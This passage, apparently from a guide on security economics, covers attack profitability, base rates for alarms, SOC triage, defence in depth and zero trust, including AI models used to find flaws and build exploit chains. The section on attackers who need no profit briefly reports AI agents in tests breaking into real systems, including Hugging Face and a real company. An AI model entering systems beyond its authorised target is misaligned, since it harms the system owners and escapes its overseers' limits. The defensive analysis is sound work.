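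| Victim | What a successful thief keeps | Average result per attempt at $200 | Average result per attempt at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payroll firm, in the week wages are due | $40,000 | gain of $200 | gain of $395 |
| A dental practice locked out of its records | $8,000 | loss of $120 | gain of $75 |
| A family that would pay to get its photographs back | $700 | loss of $193 | gain of $2 |
| An old tablet used only for recipes | $50 | loss of $199.50 | loss of $4.50 |

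The payroll firm was worth attacking at either price, so its threat model should have included this thief all along. The drop in price matters most for the dental practice, which wasn't worth attacking at $200 but is at $5, so it now needs defences it could previously do without. At $5, the family is only just worth attacking, and the tablet still isn't.

Defences make attacks less profitable by lowering their success rate. If installing updates promptly and checking payments a second time cut that rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, an attacker who spends $5 per attempt must gain at least $5,000 from each success to break even, so the family is no longer worth attacking.

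Unlike the cost of the attack itself, the cost of cashing out arises only after a success. If each success also requires a $400 payment to a mule, the smallest worthwhile victim rises only slightly for the expensive attack, from $20,000 to $20,400, but from $500 to $900 for the cheap one. As break-ins get cheaper, who is worth attacking depends more on how hard it is to collect the money.

### Do real costs and victims fit?

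In 2025, Carlini and colleagues examined whether language models could change these calculations. They modelled the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. Human attackers usually have to choose between tailoring attacks to a few victims and using the same attack on millions. They expected language models to remove the need to choose, and to make it worth looking for flaws in software with few users.

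To test the point about little-used software, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than a thousand users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. One extension took its settings from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so whoever bought the address could have inserted malicious code into the pages its users visited. The search cost $270. Large companies paid an average of $501 for a report of a flaw of this general kind in products with millions of users. The researchers concluded that, at that price, criminals had little reason to bother with tiny extensions.

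Other experiments covered what an intruder could do after getting in. Most ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment, but many people have backups and would pay more to keep a secret. The researchers looked for such secrets in half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone each employee wrote to, and from one man's messages it correctly identified an affair with a colleague. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. A simpler search for passwords cost $60 to $100 with cheaper models and found about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, which cost $1.50.

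They also had a model operate a bank's website from inside the customer's browser and send $500 to an address they had chosen. This took 11 clicks, seven form entries and about $3 of computing. The researchers relayed the model's commands by hand, and they note that the real bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays anyone new, which would block the attack.

Carlini and colleagues judged in May 2025 that all of these attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable, but they did not expect that to last. The price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years, depending on the task. They thought more people would come to need precautions previously meant for officials, dissidents and the rich.

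Costs in 2026 support them. In *Failure got cheap*, a blog post on the economics of these attacks, lucavauda calculates that Mythos Preview's search for the old OpenBSD flaw cost about $20 an attempt. According to the same post, a working attack on a known Linux flaw cost under $2,000 and took about a day. The cheapest open-model runs on AISI's simulated networks cost less than $5, so the computing for one attempt could plausibly cost that little. These amounts exclude the cost of finding suitable victims and collecting the money.

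The evidence about victims is more mixed. ARTEX's users exploited neglected systems, roughly as the 2025 paper predicted, but they did not limit themselves to small gains, and their reported targets were organisations, not households. The evidence now gives good reason to expect that a neglected system will attract skilled attackers, but much less reason to think that ordinary families already face blackmail tailored to their own emails. A few reported cases also cannot show how many similar firms escaped.

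The most difficult exploits are still expensive. According to lucavauda, one broker offers up to $7 million for a complete method of taking over an iPhone. A buyer who pays that much is unlikely to risk exposing the method by using it on a payroll firm.

Collecting the money may still hold criminals back, because a better model does not supply more money mules. But Herley was writing mainly about stolen bank passwords. In ransomware and blackmail, the victims send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, and no bank can simply reverse the payment. Herley noted that ransomware works best on people without good backups. Backups do not help against blackmail over a secret, which is a reason to take the Enron experiment seriously even though it cost too much at the time.

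### Attackers who need no profit

Herley limits his argument to people who attack for money, but many attackers have other motives. In 1996 hackers changed the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". The first threat on Mickens's list is a former partner who breaks into someone's email to embarrass them. The payroll firm's dismissed employee is not motivated by money either, so the firm's modest bank balance will not deter them.

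An attack can also do a lot of harm without earning the attacker anything. Intruders spent several hours getting into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at the magazine *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account. Herley replies that they would probably have struggled to make money from it, which may be true. But an owner who considers only what a thief could earn will underestimate losses like Honan's wiped devices.

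Making an attack unprofitable is less likely to deter spies, because they want information and may already own the tools. But they cannot give everyone their full attention, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out their most elaborate operations infrequently. Some states also steal for money. lucavauda cites estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, so a company that holds a lot of it should expect attackers with a state's skills to try to steal it.

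Stray AI agents choose their victims largely without regard to their value. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took some 17,600 recorded actions, most of which led nowhere, and did not try to sell or ransom anything. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Another Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one using exposed login details and a common type of website flaw. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

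Anthropic found three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. AISI found a much higher rate, but it had deliberately loosened the restrictions on its models. Very few firms are likely to encounter a stray agent at present. If one does, being small or poor will not protect it, though closing unused accounts and fixing well-known flaws might.

The payroll firm can now revise its list of attacks to ignore. It can keep ignoring attacks on drive firmware and the multimillion-dollar phone exploit, because the people who have such things have better uses for them. It should now plan for attacks on the neglected timesheet portal and for the email written for one bookkeeper, because an AI system can do much of the work for both. The client that supplies the weapons manufacturer is a harder case, because the firm cannot keep out a determined intelligence agency. But it can delete any information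 about that client's staff that it doesn't need.

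## How likely is a compromise, and when should a warning sign be acted on?

Suppose the security software on a laptop at the payroll firm reports a suspicious file. The firm could ignore the alarm, investigate it, or wipe and rebuild the laptop. To choose, it needs to know how likely the laptop is to be compromised, and it can't work that out from the alarm alone. It also needs a *base rate*, which is how common compromise is among comparable machines before taking any warning signs into account.

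### How common is compromise?

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a good recent source for ordinary businesses. Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025, and 43 per cent reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. That figure is much too high to use as a base rate of compromise, because it includes businesses that only received a fraudulent email. Only 1 per cent said an outsider had got into their files or networks, and 1 per cent reported a ransomware attack.

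The survey counts only attacks that businesses noticed and were willing to report. Among large businesses, 3 per cent reported an outsider in their files or networks and 7 per cent reported ransomware. DSIT suggests that smaller organisations may report fewer attacks partly because they monitor their systems less closely, so being small is little reassurance for the payroll firm. The survey also leaves out households, for which DSIT points to the Crime Survey for England and Wales. A family can use the business figure only as a rough guide, because it probably has less to steal than a business but is also less likely to notice a theft.

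The chance that a machine is compromised today depends on both the yearly rate of compromise and how long intruders stay. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, gives a median stay before discovery of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. If 1 business in 100 has an intruder each year and the intruder stays 14 days, about 1 in 2,600 has one on any given day. With a stay of 122 days, it is about 1 in 300. The examples below use 1 in 1,000, which is between these two figures but could easily be several times too high or too low.

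Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations of targeted attacks, so they leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. They therefore probably understate how long intruders stay, and they cannot be used to estimate how many organisations escaped. Only 52 per cent of these victims found the first evidence themselves. An outsider told 34 per cent, and the attacker told the other 14 per cent, often in a ransom demand.

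Both sources describe 2025, before criminals had ARTEX or anyone had announced Mythos Preview. Mandiant attributed the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures. Anyone who runs a neglected internet-facing server should assume a higher rate of compromise now than in 2025.

### What an alarm adds

People often forget the base rate when they interpret a test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being sick.

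Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for computers. If *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of compromised machines on which the alarm sounds, and *f* is the share of clean machines on which it sounds, then:

probability of compromise after an alarm = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 is compromised, and an alarm goes off on 90 per cent of compromised machines and 1 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100,000 machines, 100 are compromised, and 90 of those raise an alarm. Of the 99,900 clean machines, 999 also raise one. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so a machine with an alarm has about an 8 per cent chance of being compromised, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for a machine without one.

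The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a sign is on a compromised machine than on a clean one. Here it is 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the alarm (1 to 999) by this ratio gives the odds after it (90 to 999), which is the same 8 per cent. If the firm then finds a second sign with a likelihood ratio of 10, the chance of compromise rises to about 47 per cent. This works only if the two signs are independent, so two programs that flag the same harmless file count as one sign.

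Many everyday signs have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Nachreiner (2014), in *The Perfect InfoSec Mindset*, admits that whenever a program crashes or his display flashes, his first thought is that somebody has hacked him. That reaction is a poor guide, even for someone who works at a security company, as he did. Clean computers often crash, so a crash should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a computer is compromised. An email from the bank about a payment nobody at the firm made is far more worrying.

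Axelsson applied the rule to a small network with a few dozen machines. He assumed a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, a third of its alarms would be false. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of all its alarms would be real.

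Missed intrusions make alarms less reliable, but much less so than false alarms do. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58 per cent of alarms are correct if the detector catches 70 per cent of intrusions, and 66 per cent are correct if it catches all of them. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit how useful a detector can be. Studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false, though he had no experiments on security staff to draw on.

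### When is a response worth its cost?

Suppose that rebuilding the laptop costs *R* and prevents a loss of *L* if the laptop is compromised. If the firm does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of compromise. Rebuilding is worthwhile when this expected loss is greater than *R*, which happens when *p* is greater than the *action threshold*, *R*/*L*.

If a rebuild costs $2,000 and would prevent a $50,000 loss, the threshold for rebuilding is a 4 per cent chance of compromise. After the alarm, the chance is 8 per cent, so the firm should rebuild. If only $10,000 is at stake, the threshold is 20 per cent and the firm should look for a cheaper check first. The table shows how much the answer depends on the base rate.

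| Machines compromised before the alarm | Chance of compromise after the alarm | If $50,000 is at stake (threshold 4%) | If $10,000 is at stake (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | Make a cheaper check | Make a cheaper check |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | Rebuild | Make a cheaper check |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | Rebuild | Rebuild |

A cheap check can save more than it costs. Suppose that for $100 a specialist can examine the laptop, and that the examination identifies 90 per cent of compromised machines but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If the laptop fails the check, the chance of compromise rises from 8 to about 62 per cent, and the firm should rebuild even with only $10,000 at stake. If it passes, the chance falls to about 1 per cent and the firm can keep using it. This plan costs about $420 on average, including losses from compromises the specialist misses, compared with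 about $830 for ignoring the alarm and $2,000 for rebuilding straight away.

The check would also be better than an immediate rebuild when $50,000 is at stake, but only if the intruder does no damage while the firm waits for the result. That is a risky assumption now that ARTEX's users can gain privileged access within three hours. Also, one group often breaks in and then hands access to another, which does the damage. Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

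The firm can deal with this by disconnecting the laptop first and investigating afterwards. If an hour offline costs $50 in lost work and protects $50,000, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, so even a fairly weak alarm justifies disconnecting it. On the day wages are due, being offline might cost much more, and the threshold would be higher. Disconnecting some machines can also be dangerous. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) describes how cutting off a suspect device in a power grid can leave operators unable to see or control part of the grid. Any such harm should be counted in *R*.

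*L* covers only the loss that the response can still prevent. If a thief has already copied the payroll records, rebuilding the laptop will not undo that, though it may stop the thief from redirecting next month's wages. If a rebuild would prevent only half the loss, the threshold for doing it is twice as high.

### Thousands of alarms a day

The payroll firm can consider each alarm separately, but a large organisation may get thousands a day. It usually has a *security operations centre*, a team that watches its systems and decides which alarms to investigate (triage).

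In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied one such team at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, where nine people protected thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The researchers compared 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 with the team's reports on successful attacks.

The researchers classified the 14.4 million alerts raised from December 2020 to July 2022. Only 1,114, about 0.01 per cent, were linked to successful attacks. At least 27 per cent came from failed attacks. Another 49 per cent were what practitioners call benign triggers, where the alert correctly matches a rule but has an innocent explanation, such as the centre's own scan for weaknesses. The researchers could not explain the rest. An automatic system blocked the source of about 45 per cent of the alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day, about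 1,500 per team member.

A single break-in accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server started scanning other computers, but no analyst recognised the attack until 7:11. In another case, someone used an internal account to mine bitcoin, which produced one alert on a day with almost 25,000 others.

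The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks the team knew about from 2018 to 2022. Account owners or other outside sources found those four, in which the intruders mostly did little on the network that would attract attention. The data come from only one research centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues did not have the alerts from software on individual machines. The results still support Axelsson's argument, except that most of the alerts they could explain were accurate reports of harmless or unsuccessful activity. A more accurate detector would not get rid of those alerts, because dismissing them requires knowing, for example, that a midnight scan was run by the centre itself.

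Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter to the people who handle them. In 2019, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 members of security operations centres, who complained about the volume of alerts but were not worried about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives* (2022), then surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates and that people had to check the results by hand. Their later interviews with 21 practitioners suggested that the findings differ because staff regard most false positives as benign triggers, which are alerts correctly set off by legitimate activity. An experienced analyst may dismiss a familiar one in seconds, but could also dismiss a real attack that looks like it.

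*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a test in which 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre were given six real cases from their own workplace and asked whether each alarm was true or false, and why. The analysts were right 83 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the real cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that many correct answers came from habit or guesswork, which may not help against an unfamiliar attack. If an analyst is right 83 per cent of the time on both true and false alarms, a verdict of "true" has a likelihood ratio of about 5. It would raise the 8 per cent in the payroll example to about 30 per cent, which is useful but not conclusive.

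### What AI has changed in triage

Language models are now common in this work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 on using AI to filter and rank alerts, connect related ones and explain them to analysts. Some systems also act on their own. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions, closes harmless alerts by itself and reportedly misses few real threats. It also notes that companies selling AI agents for this work advertise large speed gains.

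People still seem to make most decisions about security alerts. According to *REFINE* (2026), a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues found that analysts used language models mainly to help them understand alerts and seldom to decide what to do about them. *REFINE* also argues that many automated systems apply fixed rules, even though an organisation's priorities keep changing. For example, a scan that was suspicious last month may be routine after the company hires a new security contractor. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) notes that sending every alert to a model in the cloud is slow and expensive, and that privacy rules may forbid it.

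Accuracy claims can mislead because real attacks are so rare. At the Illinois centre, a program that dismissed every alert from 2020 to 2022 would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time, but would have missed every attack. A buyer should ask how many real attacks a system was tested on and how many it caught. Few organisations have enough attacks of their own to answer that with confidence.

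If the systems do work, their main benefit is to make a first look at each alert cheaper and faster. This lowers *R* for that first look, so a team can investigate alerts it would once have ignored. They could also help with attacks that start at 3:42 in the morning. Mandiant now advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second group may be about to take over. Nine people could hardly do that with 14,000 alerts a day unless they had software that filters the alerts or combines related ones into a single case.

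### If the intruder can hide

So far, the alarm has been much more likely to sound on a compromised machine than on a clean one. Suppose the intruder can hide as completely as the one in the storage drive, so that the alarm sounds on 1 per cent of compromised machines and 1 per cent of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the chance of compromise remains 1 in 1,000 whether the alarm sounds or stays silent for a year. The firm has to decide using only the base rate and what it stands to lose.

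If a hidden intruder and no intruder would look the same, then seeing nothing cannot make an intruder more likely. Some people assume the worst anyway, and may even treat the lack of evidence as proof of the intruder's skill. Nachreiner discusses the well-known case of BadBIOS, malware that a respected researcher said could infect any type of computer and spread through high-pitched sound. Parts of the story were technically plausible, so Nachreiner thought it was worth looking into. He asked whether anyone had a sample others could examine or logs that supported the story. Nobody did, so he advised taking no action.

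Intrusions that are never discovered would make the published base rates too low. Suppose four go undiscovered for every one included in the firm's estimate. The chance that the laptop is compromised would then be 1 in 200, and with $50,000 at stake the expected loss would be $250, still far less than the $2,000 cost of a rebuild. If the firm assumes the worst and rebuilds the laptop today without any sign of trouble, it will have almost the same reason to rebuild it again soon. The rebuild also might not remove an intruder hiding in the firmware.

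It is also probable that only some intruders will be able to hide perfectly. If one in ten can, and the alarm works as before on the rest, a machine that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 5,200 chance of being compromised. That is higher than the 1 in 10,000 calculated earlier, but still lower than 1 in 1,000. As AI attackers improve, a clean scan will probably become gradually less reassuring.

With much more at stake, the base rate alone can justify action. If a machine protects something worth $10 million, the threshold for a $2,000 rebuild is 0.02 per cent, which is below the base rate of 0.1 per cent, so the owner should not wait for an alarm. It may make sense to limit what the machine can do by itself and, if a rebuild would remove an intruder, to rebuild it on a regular schedule.

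### Signs that are hard to suppress

An intruder who controls a laptop can change what the laptop reports, but does not automatically control anything else. Mandiant has seen intruders delete logs and disguise the dates on altered files. It recommends sending copies of logs to a central store immediately, so the evidence survives if the intruder takes over the original machine. It also recommends an alert for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs. To avoid setting off that alert, an intruder has to keep producing records that look normal.

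The store needs to keep those records long enough to show how an intruder got in. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, but Mandiant found that intrusions involving a stealthy back door called BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days. An organisation that discovers such an intrusion may already have deleted the record of how it began.

Another useful warning sign is an attempt to use decoy credentials. The payroll firm could leave a file on the laptop containing a username and password that look valuable but have no legitimate use, and have a separate service watch for anyone who tries them. Suppose that only 20 per cent of intruders try them, and that an employee or a scanning tool does so by mistake on 1 clean machine in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 20,000, so one use of the password raises the chance of compromise from 1 in 1,000 to about 95 per cent. This alarm is far more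 convincing than the first one because false alarms are so rare. A careful intruder may suspect a trap and leave the password alone, so the firm cannot conclude much if nobody uses it.

An intruder who came for data or money will find it even harder to avoid moving it. AISI caught its straying agents by detecting such movement. The payroll firm can check the bank's own list of payments for missing money, but it should use another device, because the compromised laptop could display a false balance. The payment may already have left by then, so the firm still needs the bank to ask for confirmation on a separate phone before it sends a payment.

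## How much protection do several layers of defence give?

The bank's phone confirmation helps because a thief who controls the laptop still cannot send a payment without the phone. This is *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that one failure does not give the attacker everything. How much the extra layers help depends largely on whether they can fail together.

### Layers that fail together

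Suppose a thief who wants to divert wages from the payroll firm must get past three layers: the login to the firm's network, a second login to the payroll program, and a manager's approval of the payment. The thief gets past each layer 10 per cent of the time. If the layers are independent, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, the thief gets past all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of attempts.

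Now suppose all three layers rely on the same login service, and 5 per cent of the time the thief can take it over. The thief can then sign in as the bookkeeper and approve the payment as the manager. In the other 95 per cent of cases the layers work as before, so the thief's overall chance of success is 5 per cent plus 95 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or about 5.1 per cent.

| Defence | Attempts that get through |
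|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers, with a shared fault 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| Six layers, with the same shared fault | 5.0% |
| Three layers, with a shared fault 1% of the time | 1.1% |

Doubling the number of layers here barely reduces the risk, but making the shared fault rarer removes most of it. The firm would gain more from having the manager approve payments on a phone that doesn't use the firm's login service than from adding a third password.

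Layers that share no parts can also fail together, because a skilled attacker is good at beating all of them. Suppose nine attackers in ten get past each layer 1 per cent of the time, and the tenth does so 90 per cent of the time. The average is still about 10 per cent per layer, but about 7 per cent of attempts now get past all three layers, nearly all of them by the skilled attacker. If cheap AI doubled the share of skilled attackers, about 15 per cent would get through. A firm's past success against ordinary criminals is therefore a poor guide to how its layers would do against a much better attacker.

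### How many tries the attacker gets

Even if each attempt has only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts that nobody notices have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At $5 each, they would cost $5,000, much less than the $40,000 a thief could take from the payroll firm.

Detection changes this by limiting the number of tries. If the firm notices one failed attempt in ten and then shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1 per cent. If it notices only one in a hundred, the chance still falls to about 9 per cent. So a mediocre alarm can be worth having if someone acts on it.

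The 0.1 per cent figure also assumes that a thief who fails at the third layer has to start again at the first, but real intruders often keep the access they have gained. A thief who can stay inside the network while working on the payroll login needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 30 in all, instead of 1,000. The firm can reduce this advantage by making logins expire and regularly rebuilding exposed machines. It also needs to watch for failed logins inside the network, since they may come from an intruder who has already passed the first layer.

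### Tedious barriers and hard barriers

Some protections only slow an attacker down, while others block the attack unless the attacker finds another flaw. In their April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues suggest that protections that only slow an attacker down may become much weaker, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect protections that block attacks to remain important.

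They give two examples of hard barriers, KASLR and W^X. KASLR loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. W^X stops any area of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker can't simply write in new code and run it.

The report's best evidence for hard barriers comes from Linux. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it gained full control by combining two, three or four flaws. For example, it used one flaw to find where the kernel was in memory and another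 to change the data that set its own privileges. KASLR, which hides the kernel's location, was a hard barrier only until the model found a second flaw that revealed it. Both flaws were in the same kernel, and a model that is good at finding one is likely to be good at finding the other, so these layers are less independent than they look.

A barrier also has to be switched on and cover the code under attack. The model took over FreeBSD, another operating system, through a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing service. FreeBSD did not randomise its kernel's location, and its standard check for this type of memory error did not cover the affected code.

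There is less evidence on tedious barriers. In the FreeBSD attack, the model had to fit over 1,000 bytes of instructions into a 200-byte space, so it split them across six requests. It also needed a value with about four billion possibilities, and found that the server would reveal most of the necessary information to anyone who asked. These obstacles would have slowed a person down. But the researchers did not compare the same attacks with and without tedious protections, so their warning is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result.

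Browsers have more layers. The 181 Firefox exploits described earlier worked against a test version of the part that runs code from web pages, without the *sandbox* that normally surrounds it. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over does not also control the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that even a serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the attacker must combine it with others to escape the sandbox.

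Mythos Preview can sometimes build such chains. Carlini and colleagues report that it combined four flaws in one browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. A later test, ExploitBench, gives a better idea of how much one layer protects. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8 has its own inner sandbox. Mythos Preview got past it and ran code of its choice with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard tools, although one did it twice with its own special software. In May 2026, this layer therefore stopped nearly every model and about half of the best one's attempts. An attacker who got through would have controlled only a browser tab and would still have had to escape the outer sandbox.

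Results from tests without these layers should be read more cautiously. In ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 by using the intended flaw within two hours each, but the researchers had switched off protections such as KASLR and the V8 sandbox.

### Removing an assumption

Mozilla's report also describes a defence that did not depend on anticipating each attack. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects get their behaviour. Mozilla froze the templates by default so that nobody could alter them, instead of fixing each case. When it later used AI models to look for escapes, it saw in its logs that the models had tried this route many times and that the frozen templates had stopped them.

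*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts these two approaches. Someone with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks each one. Someone with a security mindset also looks for the assumptions that the system's safety depends on, and tries to need fewer of them.

Yudkowsky's main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that a thief will read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key in a special part of the disk. They could encrypt that key too and hide a second key elsewhere, and so on, up to seven keys. But a thief who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk. This is the shared fault from the arithmetic above, and it means the other keys add little. The extra code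 for hiding keys may also contain the flaw that lets the thief in.

The better solution is not to store the passwords. The computer instead stores a *hash* of each one, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file still doesn't have anything the computer will accept as a password. Yudkowsky would also keep the file private, in case the hashing has an unknown weakness, and mix random data into each hash to help protect people who chose bad passwords. He accepts extra layers but wants one main defence that should work by itself. He compares relying on many layers without one to an amateur applying twenty home-made codes in sequence, all of which an intern at the US National Security Agency cracks in an afternoon.

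Blocking imagined attacks is less reliable when the attacker is a capable AI, because the defender has to think of each attack before the attacker does, and a model can try thousands of routes through a program that no person has considered. A thief who steals a password hash, however imaginative, still has to work out the password, which is hard unless the password is easy to guess. But many systems have no equivalent of the hash. A browser has to run code from strangers, and nobody knows how to build a single perfect barrier around that code, so browser makers rely on several imperfect ones.

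### Zero trust

Company networks have traditionally relied on the dangerous assumption that anyone inside the network belongs there. Kindervag's *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, introduced the *zero trust* model as an alternative. The title comes from an old saying, quoted by Forrester, that a network should be like an M&M, with "a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy center". According to Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security* (2010), Kindervag wanted companies to stop dividing networks into trusted and untrusted parts and to inspect all traffic, including their own.

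*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST, is the US government's standard account of zero trust. It compares the old arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can walk around the whole boarding area. Zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, and being inside the network does not grant access.

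Suppose the payroll firm's bookkeeper wants to open the wages database. A gate in front of the database receives the request and passes it to a program called the policy engine. The engine checks who is asking and whether their job requires the data. It can also check whether the laptop belongs to the firm and is up to date, and whether the time and pattern of use are normal. If the engine approves, the gate opens a session for that database alone, with the fewest permissions the task needs. The bookkeeper needs separate approval to open the client email archive, and the gate can end a session if the laptop starts behaving oddly.

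An intruder who steals the receptionist's password therefore gets only what the receptionist can use, and has to pass another check to reach anything else. Zero trust does much less against an intruder whose stolen account already has access to what they want. Rose and colleagues note that someone with a human resources employee's login and work laptop may still be able to open the employee database. The rules also don't fully apply to services for outsiders. The payroll firm can require a second login step on its timesheet portal, but it has little control over how well its sixty clients look after their computers.

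### Assuming that someone is already inside

Rose and colleagues want every machine to act as if an attacker were already on the network. The principle of *assume breach* applies the same assumption to planning. A firm picks a part of its system, supposes that an intruder controls it, and works out what the intruder could do next. A neglected part, such as a timesheet portal, is a good place to start.

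The firm first looks at the portal's permissions. If the portal's account can read the whole payroll database, an intruder who takes over the portal can too. Under *least privilege*, the portal could add new timesheets but not read salaries or change bank details. The firm then separates the portal from everything else, so the machine it runs on cannot connect to the bookkeeper's laptop or the backup system. If these machines share an administrator password, an intruder who steals it can undo much of this separation.

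The next layer is limits on outgoing traffic. A portal has to answer clients, but it rarely needs to start connections to unfamiliar computers. If the firm blocks those connections, the intruder will find it harder to download tools or send out stolen records, and each blocked attempt is a warning. The firm still has to allow some traffic, such as the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, and intruders can hide data in it.

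Separation may still fail, so the firm keeps a backup that is physically disconnected, or that nobody can alter with the firm's ordinary administrator accounts. An intruder who controls the whole network then can't destroy the backup too. The firm needs copies from several dates, because the latest may already contain the intruder's changes. It also needs to practise restoring them. A rehearsal might reveal, before a real emergency, that the only copy of the decryption key is on the server the firm is pretending to have lost. Backups and rehearsals can't bring back stolen secrets, but they limit how much an intruder can damage, however they got in.

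### How much does this reduce breaches?

The evidence that zero trust prevents breaches is weak. Aiello's doctoral dissertation, *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2024), describes a substantial gap in knowledge about how effective it is. The dissertation cites a survey in which 43 per cent of professionals said their companies already had zero trust products and another 46 per cent said they were moving towards them. It also cites a study in which organisations that adopted the model reported large improvements in their security. But the organisations were judging their own results, and those that have just paid for an expensive project may be inclined to call it a success.

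Aiello's own research used a questionnaire to identify the protections that make up a mature zero trust system. He says the term is loosely defined and organisations have no standard way to measure their progress, so two companies that claim to use zero trust may have quite different protections. Companies that adopt it may also have larger security teams, which would reduce breaches anyway, and better monitoring, which would make them report more breaches. A survey can't easily separate these effects from the effect of zero trust. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products. This work shows that companies can put zero trust into practice, but it doesn't show how many break-ins that prevents.

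AISI's tests provide some indirect evidence. The added security on its Zero Energy network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. That network differs from AISI's easier ones in too many ways to tell which protection stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the results are consistent with the evidence from browsers, where layers stop weaker attackers and slow stronger ones but don't keep out the best.

The individual practices have a stronger case than the zero trust label, because it is easy to see how they work. For example, a portal cannot leak salaries if it has no way to read them, as long as that restriction holds. Nobody has measured well how often such restrictions hold in practice.

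### When a layer makes things worse

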